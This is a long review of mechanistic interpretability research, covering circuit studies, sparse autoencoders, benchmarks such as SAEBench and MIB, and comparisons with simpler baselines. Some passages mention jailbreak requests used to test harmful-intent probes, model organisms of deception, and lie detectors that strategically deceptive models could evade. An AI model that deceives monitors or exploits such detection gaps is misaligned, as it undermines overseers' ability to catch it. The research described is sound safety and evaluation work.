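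Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to make the model fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, and the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Casper wanted to see more of this kind of use, though Wang and colleagues admitted someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

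Interpretability researchers defended the narrowness of the work by comparing it to biology, where studying one species closely teaches lessons about others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They gave the same task to GPT-2 small and to five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random training seed. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer, a narrower target than the full circuit. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others two. Under a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others three. Researchers therefore can't assume that a map of one model fits a retrained copy, although the general strategy might still carry over.

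### Bigger models

In July 2023, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Of the model sizes tested, only the largest did clearly better than guessing when it had to name the letter of the right answer. It scored 68%, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%.

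The existing tools worked on the larger model, Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components that accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Some heads seemed to attend to "the nth item in the list" and copy its label, but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did. Casper had found much the same problem with his sentence about Charlie's birthday. The task was also still a toy one. The team deliberately studied only how Chinchilla selects the letter, because that part was algorithmic, and left out how it determines the answer.

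In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that after the one-layer work there had been "a major concern" that sparse autoencoders might not scale to leading models and so might not help with safety. They trained three on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. They didn't pick a task, but looked at whatever features came out. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception.

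This work moved beyond small models and simple tasks, but it also explained less. A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it computes, and the team warned that a feature for lying doesn't mean that the model lies. The autoencoders also captured only part of the activations, explaining at least 65% of the variance. In the largest autoencoder, with 34 million features, 65% of the features never switched on in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with only 2% in the smallest, which had 1 million. Making the autoencoder 32 times larger therefore produced only about 11 times as many working features. Anthropic's later circuit tracing connected features into computations, again in a commercial model.

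Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already been using larger models, advised against small ones when it announced its pragmatic approach in December 2025. Its list of "robustly useful" settings for exploratory research left out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and constructed model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known problem. The team thought these were so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that researchers could easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It accepted that such settings could produce great projects, but held them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing safety goal and a convincing proxy task, a measurable stand-in for that goal. In a footnote, it was more positive about model organisms built to show one specific safety problem.

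This is a large concession, especially from Nanda's team at DeepMind, but the team accepted Casper's conclusion without accepting all of his reasons. Casper expected dangerous failures to have mechanisms nobody could guess. The team thought that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. It was willing to work with the legible part and leave the rest unexplained. If the dangerous failures are in the tail, this approach will miss them in large models as much as in small ones.

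### Small models as a first step

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay he presented as his personal opinion. Gao thought researchers should learn to explain small models completely before moving to larger ones. He thought an interpretable version of GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, would teach them a lot about making GPT-2 interpretable.

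His evidence came from a project the month before, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team deleted as much of the model as they could without hurting performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in an ordinary model of similar ability.

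One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

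Another circuit tracks whether the current token is inside a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail to detect the nesting in a long enough list. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This supports Gao's view better than the small circuits do, because the researchers learned something from a sparse model that was also true of models not designed to be readable.

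Gao compared these circuits with the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. That circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,600 channels in all, and still left out the MLPs. The sparse circuits needed about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour that he judged roughly as complex. They also passed a somewhat harder test. Wang and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its output with an average over similar sentences, which could preserve some information about the sentence's structure, while Gao's team used averages over all kinds of training text.

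Gao himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison: his team had trained new models from scratch to be interpretable, whereas GPT-2 small was an existing model. He guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models. In an early attempt, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since reported that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's remaining weights can be explained one at a time. The same isn't true of ordinary models, so the bridges still have to translate between two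 very different kinds of model.

Several of Casper's complaints also apply to Gao and colleagues' work on sparse models. They wrote the tasks by hand and chose three circuits to interpret because the circuits looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues wrote that fully interpreting frontier models this way would be infeasible.

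Gao doesn't deny that the tasks are simple, but he disputes the last step of Casper's argument, that success on them is weak evidence about anything harder. Gao is right only if small and large models share recurring patterns, so that learning to read one model helps with the next. His own paper raised the possibility that more capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, Casper's second step would be true, and working up from small models would eventually stop helping.

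A commenter on the essay doubted that people could ever fully understand a large model, and said that self-repair and negative heads cause problems in practice even for good partial arguments. Wang's team had found both in GPT-2 small, where backup heads produce the self-repair and negative heads work against the right answer.

### Unexplained models with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agreed with Gao that small models deserved more attention, and showed how hard they can be to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

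ARC sets a demanding standard for an explanation, which should let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights without running it on examples. This is possible for a network that compares only two numbers, x₀ and x₁. A person can write a perfect network by hand, in which one neuron holds max(0, x₁ − x₀), another holds max(0, x₀ − x₁), and whichever is positive shows which number is smaller. The trained network does almost the same thing, but when the two numbers are close, it weighs them slightly unequally, by about 1 part in 2¹¹, so it gets some near-ties wrong. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by testing would take tens of thousands of examples.

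The 432-parameter network handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC couldn't analyse them this way. ARC could use the idea to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, but still couldn't derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

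ARC challenged readers to find a method that estimates the model's accuracy as well as random testing does, using the same amount of computing. Random testing is hard to beat because, with 10,000 random lists, its typical error is only √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. Readers who tried the challenge found formulas that fitted some of the neurons well, but ARC wanted the result deduced from the weights, not just observed.

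AlgZoo presents problems for both sides. Any programmer can write code to find the second-largest number in a list, but that didn't tell ARC how a network does it. This counts against Casper's view that researchers could easily guess how networks do toy tasks, and it suggests that a simple task can test a method if the standard for explanations is high enough. But ARC also considers understanding such networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, and by its standard the field had barely started. Gao's circuits looked much more encouraging partly because his team had trained the models to be readable and set a lower standard for explanations.

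### Automating the guesses

A commenter under Casper's post thought that his call to automate the proposal of hypotheses asked for slightly too much. People could stay involved as long as their work grew much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. At that rate, a model the size of Chinchilla would take only about a third more human work than GPT-2 small, since ln(70 billion)/ln(117 million) ≈ 1.34.

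Three months after Casper's post, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* conceded that having people inspect neurons "doesn't scale well". The project used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2, but most of the explanations were poor. More capable models wrote better explanations, which suggested that the method would improve with time, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. The explanations also covered only which text makes a neuron fire, not the mechanism behind it or the neuron's effect on the rest of the network, so the project automated the easier part of the work. OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as a researcher does.

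By 2026, researchers were building AI agents to do interpretability work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) included the indirect-object circuit among its test cases and treated the heads and roles that Wang's team had published as the correct answers. Those answers have been public since 2022, so an agent might remember them, and success on this circuit alone would be weak evidence that it can propose new hypotheses.

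Reading an unfamiliar network's weights is closer to what Casper had in mind. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes a November 2026 paper by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, who gave frontier models the raw weights of a neural network as text. The models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, could interpret and modify the weights. As the title of his post indicates, Willison found that a much smaller model running on a laptop could interpret them too. In these experiments a machine proposes the hypothesis, a step that only people could do in 2023. However, the network has to be small enough to write out as text, as ARC's unexplained network of 432 numbers is. Chinchilla's 70 billion numbers would not fit in any prompt.

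## Missing benchmarks: how to measure whether a tool works

Casper asked for shared tests with known right answers. Interpretability researchers already had plenty of scores, but most were internal measures. These rate a method on something that matters only within interpretability, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations. An external measure is one that a person could state without mentioning interpretability.

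Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects some loan applications, and engineers try to fix it with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction error is an internal measure. An external measure compares the share of wrong rejections the engineers fix with and without the autoencoder. Internal measures take little effort to compute, and researchers can use them before choosing an application. But they are evidence of usefulness only if better scores tend to go with better results on external measures, and until 2025 few people had checked whether they do.

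### What the internal scores measure

Training a standard sparse autoencoder minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**h**‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations **x** and the rebuilt ones **x̂**. The second adds up the feature activations **h**, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Researchers usually report the error alongside L₀, the average number of features active at once. A new design counted as progress if it had lower error at the same L₀.

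*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an autoencoder of unlimited size could reserve one entry for every possible activation. It would score perfectly, with an L₀ of 1 and no reconstruction error, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing.

Real autoencoders have a milder version of the problem, called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a sentence about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig". This improves sparsity without worsening reconstruction, but an engineer who uses the second feature to detect mammals will miss the pigs. A feature for words that start with S might also respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

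Another common score, loss recovered, measures how well the model works when it runs on the rebuilt activations:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, and H₀ is its loss when all those activations are set to zero. If these are 3, 3.35 and 10, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss. That score is high partly because zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The remaining increase of 0.35 could be as large as the difference in loss between this model and a much smaller one.

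The automated explanation score measures how often a language model correctly predicts whether a feature will be active in a passage, given only a description of the feature. Korznikov's random baselines scored nearly as well as trained autoencoders.

Circuits have a score of their own, faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the right answer is favored, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone favors the right answer as strongly as the full network does. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right answer, so a researcher who leaves them out of the circuit can get a score above 1, even though the circuit then describes the model less well because it does the task better than the model does.

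### What DeepMind regretted

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they could make any activation interpretable. In December 2025 the team wrote that it had made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster by measuring results on tasks rather than the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether its hope was realistic.

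The team had shown that autoencoders still worked on large models, and had found designs with lower error. But nobody expected the error to reach zero, and nobody knew how much was acceptable or what a given reduction would make possible. Testing autoencoders on tasks was more informative. The results suggested that autoencoders were good at finding things researchers hadn't thought to look for, but that researchers who already knew what they wanted to study did better to build a dataset for it. The team then cut back its work on autoencoders, which it still considered useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

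The team conceded this in practice before it did so in words. Two of its members, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, had already co-written *SAEBench*, which came out in March 2025.

A much wider group had made an earlier concession. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues divided reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing whether the descriptions are right. They listed testing among the field's open problems. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) summarise the warning that without extensive testing, researchers have much room for subjective interpretation and no objective way to choose between rival explanations.

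Sharkey and colleagues also defined understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. That is close to the benchmark Casper, a co-author, had asked for two years earlier. But they note that the review combines their views and doesn't necessarily represent any one author's, so co-authorship is weaker evidence of a concession than DeepMind's own statement.

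### SAEBench and its audit

*SAEBench* scores autoencoders on eight measures. Three are loss recovered, the explanation score and a test for feature absorption. The other five apply the features to a task.

| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Classifies text, for example by sentiment, using only the few most relevant features |
| RAVEL | Swaps features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still thinks Parisians speak French |
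| Spurious correlation removal | Takes a classifier that confuses profession with gender, removes the gender features, and checks whether it gets better at profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removes the features for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse |
| Unlearning | Suppresses features for hazardous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but little else |

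Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka autoencoder learns broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy. At the usual levels of sparsity, it did best on five of the measures. But it rebuilt activations less accurately than two of its rivals, so a team that judged by reconstruction alone would have chosen a different design.

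The widely used scores were similarly misleading about dictionary size, making larger dictionaries look like an improvement with almost no drawbacks. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 entries to 65,000, explanation scores and the fraction of loss recovered generally improved. But for most designs absorption got worse, and removing a fixed number of features became less effective at correcting the biased classifier.

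These results support DeepMind's regrets only if the new measures are better than the old ones. Chanin (2026), who co-wrote *SAEBench*, tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by auditing six of the SAEBench tests, including a newer version of sparse probing.

One check was to score the same autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. On targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, the scores averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. If two autoencoders were each scored once, their scores would have to differ by about 0.083, nearly as much as the average score, for the difference to be reliable.

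Chanin also scored autoencoders repeatedly during training. When the tests removed 500 features, scores for both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal tended to give higher scores to autoencoders that had learned the true features less well when the test removed many features. Chanin concluded that nobody should use either test to evaluate autoencoders.

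Both discredited tests were among the five measures on which Matryoshka autoencoders had done best. The autoencoders' lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing doesn't depend on those tests, so the case for using them is weaker but still holds.

The audit found the scores less reliable for small comparisons, which most researchers designing autoencoders need. Chanin trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. A researcher who ran such a test once would get a ranking that looked clear but was mostly due to chance.

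Most of the scores precise enough to guide small design decisions are ones that DeepMind regretted following, while scores closer to practical use are often too noisy to guide those decisions. More data may help. The most reliable test in the audit was the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, and Chanin suggested improving the rest of the suite the same way.

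### A benchmark for circuits and variables

*SAEBench* compares autoencoders with one another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets common tasks in two tracks to compare different kinds of method.

In the circuit track, a method has to find the parts of a model that matter most for a task. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, the benchmark tests circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and plots faithfulness, f, against the share of connections included, k. It then calculates two scores. The first, the area under the curve (∫f dk), rewards finding the parts that help the model do the task. The second is the area between the curve and a perfect 1 (∫|1 − f| dk), so lower is better. It rewards matching the model, including the parts that make it worse at the task.

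This distinction clears up a confusion in earlier work, in which researchers often searched for circuits with one aim and scored them by the other. On GPT-2 small's task with Mary and John, a method that entrants later submitted scored 2.43 on the first measure, meaning that its circuits preferred the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. It also scored a nearly perfect 0.03 on the second measure. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because the second measure is the average distance from 1, and a set that averages 2.43 on the first must average at least 1.43 on the second. A research team therefore has to decide whether it is looking for circuits that help the model perform well or circuits that reproduce its behavior.

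The other track tests claims about where a model stores a particular piece of information. A researcher might claim that certain features hold the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The test copies those features from a question whose answer is C into one whose answer is A. If the claim is right, the model should now answer C.

Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had studied heavily, the Mary-and-John task and simple arithmetic. They chose two others, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions, because researchers had barely studied them. They kept some test questions private, and the private Mary-and-John sentences use names and objects that never appear in the public ones. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit so that they could check a method's answer directly. This comes closest to the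 known right answers that Casper wanted, though only for a model built for the purpose.

In the second track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to find the directions that hold a given piece of information. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the model's activations. Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. That seems fair for the task in this track, which is to find a variable the researcher has already named. The track doesn't test open-ended discovery, where DeepMind's team thought autoencoders were strongest.

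A benchmark can only unify a field if researchers use it. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, organised a competition around MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods, and one team entered the other track with two. The teams made notable gains, for instance by averaging the scores of several existing methods. But the published results include no entry from the three circuit teams on the harder science questions, and the team that averaged methods reported results only for GPT-2 small and a model with half a billion parameters. The benchmark allowed tests beyond toy settings, but most entrants stayed close to them, possibly because larger models cost more to run.

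### Whether readable features are useful ones

The two benchmarks of 2025 made it possible to test an assumption behind much of the work on autoencoders, that features which are easier to understand are also better for controlling a model. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They measured interpretability with the explanation score from *SAEBench* and usefulness with AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering.

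To get a steering score, the researchers amplify a feature, such as one for cake, while the model answers ordinary requests. Another model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The final score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), so a fluent answer about cake that ignores the request scores 0.

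More interpretable autoencoders tended to steer better, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.298). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse.

Many features barely affect the output, so the weak correlation between interpretability and steering might have come from including too many of them. Wang and colleagues checked this by selecting the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next word. Steering improved by 52.5% over the best existing way of choosing features, but its correlation with interpretability disappeared. The explanation score was therefore no help in choosing between autoencoders when only the features that steer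 best were considered.

A likely reason is that the explanation score describes a feature's inputs, while steering depends on its effects. Shone and Dunlap found the same gap with their "John" neuron. The study covers only one use, and it measures interpretability with an automated score rather than by what a person learns from a feature. Still, it is direct evidence that a widely reported internal measure poorly predicts at least one external result.

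### Gao's case for internal tests

Gao disputed that researchers need practical tasks to tell whether they are making progress. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he agreed that a field needs good empirical feedback, but argued that the attempt to understand networks fully already has it. The measures he meant are also internal, but much stricter than reconstruction error.

The test for features goes further than OpenAI's scoring of neuron explanations by running the model on the activations predicted from the explanation. If the explanation misses something the model relies on, the model will perform worse.

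For circuits, Gao proposed causal scrubbing or a successor to it. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given component. The test replaces the component's activations with those from another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. For example, if a neuron records only whether a quotation opened with a single or double mark, its activation from a double-quoted line of poetry should work just as well in a double-quoted line of code. If the model's performance drops when researchers make all the swaps the hypothesis allows, the hypothesis has left something out.

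Gao said that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them gradually. The test that his own sparse circuits passed was also weaker than full causal scrubbing. He thought the obstacle to stricter testing was partly social, because nobody wants to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than the last one, and he wanted the field to give rigour more credit.

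Gao's tests avoid the main fault of reconstruction error, because a lookup table with no explanations would fail them. But a test that every method fails can't show which of two methods is better, so in practice progress still depends on the weaker measures. Passing would also show only that an explanation is correct, and Casper would say that a correct explanation isn't necessarily useful. Gao answers with a bet that correct explanations will be very valuable later, especially for models unlike today's.

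Practical tests are flawed too, because people learn to do well on the test itself. DeepMind's team, which favoured such tests, gave the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly tell themselves to lie. It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such cases and still miss every model that deceives strategically. Mueller and colleagues had the same worry, which was one reason they included tasks the field hadn't studied. Private test questions stop people from memorising answers, but they don't help if the public and private questions are narrow in the same way. Gao expected researchers to find flaws in his measures too, and regarded replacing flawed measures as normal for a healthy field.

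### Calls for common standards

By 2026, researchers were debating what the field's standards should be rather than whether it lacked them. In May, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field lacked evaluation criteria rather than new methods. They wanted researchers to judge work by whether it helps someone make a better decision outside interpretability, and to stop "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They still saw a place for exploratory work.

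They thought publishing incentives were part of the problem. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat others on an established benchmark to get published, whereas an interpretability paper can be published for its novelty alone. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

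Lan and colleagues, writing in June, cared more about whether findings are true. Two peer-reviewed papers had given conflicting explanations of how small networks carry out group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes modular addition. A third paper then found that both were partly right, and that differences in method meant their results couldn't be compared. Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could post replications, failures and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They warned that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and said guidelines were only one part of judging a study. They also acknowledged that the platform would need active users, whom they didn't yet have.

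In November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and found several of Casper's complaints still valid. Papers often reported carefully selected examples and left out failures. Many didn't compare their methods with obvious alternatives, such as random activations or single neurons. Researchers scored autoencoders by reconstruction, circuits by faithfulness and steering vectors by changes in behaviour, although people use all three to steer models.

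Fazl Barez of Oxford co-wrote all three documents, and several other people worked on two, so the documents are not independent. They show that a substantial group within the field accepts the charge, but not that everyone does.

The review proposed judging every method on five things: whether it credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether its results are stable, whether the components really cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. It gives formulas for each. For example, the necessity of a set of components is the share of performance lost without them, and their sufficiency is the share that remains with only them. The full Mary-and-John circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, but its name-mover heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because of the backup heads. Someone who reported only necessity would conclude that the heads that normally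 supply the answer hardly matter.

Most of the proposed measures are internal. Debugging utility is the closest to what Casper demanded. It is the probability that a person fixes an error with the explanation minus the probability that they fix it without. If engineers fix 45 of 100 errors with a tool's explanations and 30 without them, the tool scores 0.15. The same calculation applies to an autoencoder or a list of keywords. Barez and colleagues caution that such studies are slow and expensive, and that an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may be meaningless to a doctor or a bank's engineers.

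## Weak baselines: comparison with simpler methods

A comparison with a baseline is fair if both methods do the same task with the same data, and if the researchers put comparable effort into each. It is easy to break the last condition without meaning to. Someone who has spent a year on a new method will try dozens of settings for it, then run the standard method once with the defaults. The new method may win only because it had more attempts. (Unlike a null control, a baseline tests whether anyone needs the tool.)

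Casper complained that people held interpretability tools to a lower standard than the alternatives. In 2025 several interpretability researchers ran the comparisons he wanted on their own tools, which mostly did worse than the alternatives. An outside group had run a similar comparison for feature visualisation in 2020.

### Generated images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the images that Olah's 2017 method generates, using feature maps from InceptionV1. A feature map is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. A participant saw nine images that activated one feature map strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible, then guessed which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference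 images were either generated or ordinary photographs.

Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment, at 72% for generated images and 91% for photographs.

One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the participants were also making predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. They acknowledged that they had tested only extreme cases, in which one photograph activated the feature map strongly and the other hardly at all. Participants did about as well on randomly chosen feature maps as on ones picked for being easy to interpret. This result favors Olah's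 team, since it suggests that hand-picking may have misled readers less than Casper feared.

Casper cited this study in his 2023 post. Olah's article had used photographs to check its generated images, and Casper asked why people shouldn't use the photographs alone. A commenter pointed out that the article had answered this. Two neurons can fire on similar photographs while responding to different things in them, and generated images can show what each neuron responds to. For example, if the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs on grass, a generated image might contain only fur.

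Casper accepted that generated images can supplement photographs, and said he had never heard anyone claim that generated images were simply better. He still thought the article would have been stronger with less intuition and more testing on tasks. So the two agreed that the methods complement each other, although Borowski's team had left testing the combination to future work.

### DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment

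In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

The team chose a task on which it thought autoencoders might have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can use every number in the model's activations. It can therefore pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which may disappear in new data. A probe limited to a few autoencoder features, perhaps for violence or danger, is less able to do this. The team expected the dense probe to do better on data like its training data, but hoped the sparse one would do better on different kinds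 of data.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The team assembled 4,046 training examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. It added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. It also made some harmless by changing what they asked for, for instance how many words the harmful text contained.
2. It assembled 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless twists that the training data didn't include.
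3. It recorded Gemma's activations at layer 20 and trained a dense probe on them. It also trained probes on the single best autoencoder feature, and "k-sparse" probes on the best k features, with k from 2 to 50.
4. It compared the probes on both kinds of data.

The dense probe was close to perfect even on out-of-distribution examples. The best single feature did worse, though it sometimes came close. Sparse probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on in-distribution data, but contrary to the team's prediction, they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on out-of-distribution data.

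The team had trained its original autoencoders on ordinary text rather than on the model's conversations. To check whether this had put them at a disadvantage, it trained them further on conversations. They improved, but not enough to match the dense probe. A dense probe also did slightly worse on the autoencoders' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some relevant information.

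The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data, a benefit that the scores don't show. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to be a feature for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have done well by checking the punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, so the dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data. The team noted that this put autoencoders at a slight disadvantage, but thought it could plausibly have found the problem without them given more time.

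A commenter argued that the test was also unfair because the researchers had defined harmful intent by their labels, and a classifier trained on labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept defined that way. Gemma might use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An autoencoder that found this concept would score worse than the probe but reveal more about how Gemma works. The commenter suggested testing whether the autoencoder's features predict Gemma's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

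This is a good objection if the aim is to understand Gemma. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs to detect the exact concept the labels mark, and has little use for one that is merely similar. The team couldn't tell whether Gemma had no single concept of harmful intent or had one that the autoencoder failed to learn.

This result was one reason the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. It planned to work instead on comparing models, on model organisms of deception, and on models that reason in writing before they answer. The probing result alone wouldn't have changed its plans, but other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the baselines.

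The team was also impressed by linear probes, which it thought developers could already use to monitor leading models with little compute. By December it was also advising other researchers, in the essay by Nanda, Smith and others, to practice "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods first.

### A test on 113 datasets

A single task could easily be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this project and DeepMind's, so the two results aren't independent.

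The researchers wanted to know whether an engineer who already has the standard methods gains anything from autoencoder probes. In their test, which they called the "quiver of arrows", the engineer tries every available method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. The researchers did this with five standard methods, then again with autoencoder probes added. Adding the probes can lower the final score. Suppose the best standard method scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. The engineer would choose the probe and get a lower test score than the standard method would have given.

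With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, so they made the tasks harder in ways that might favour a small set of meaningful features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabelled up to half of the examples. On average, autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

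They also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one case, a feature for the phrase "living room" detected it almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature responded to the English words rather than the concept.

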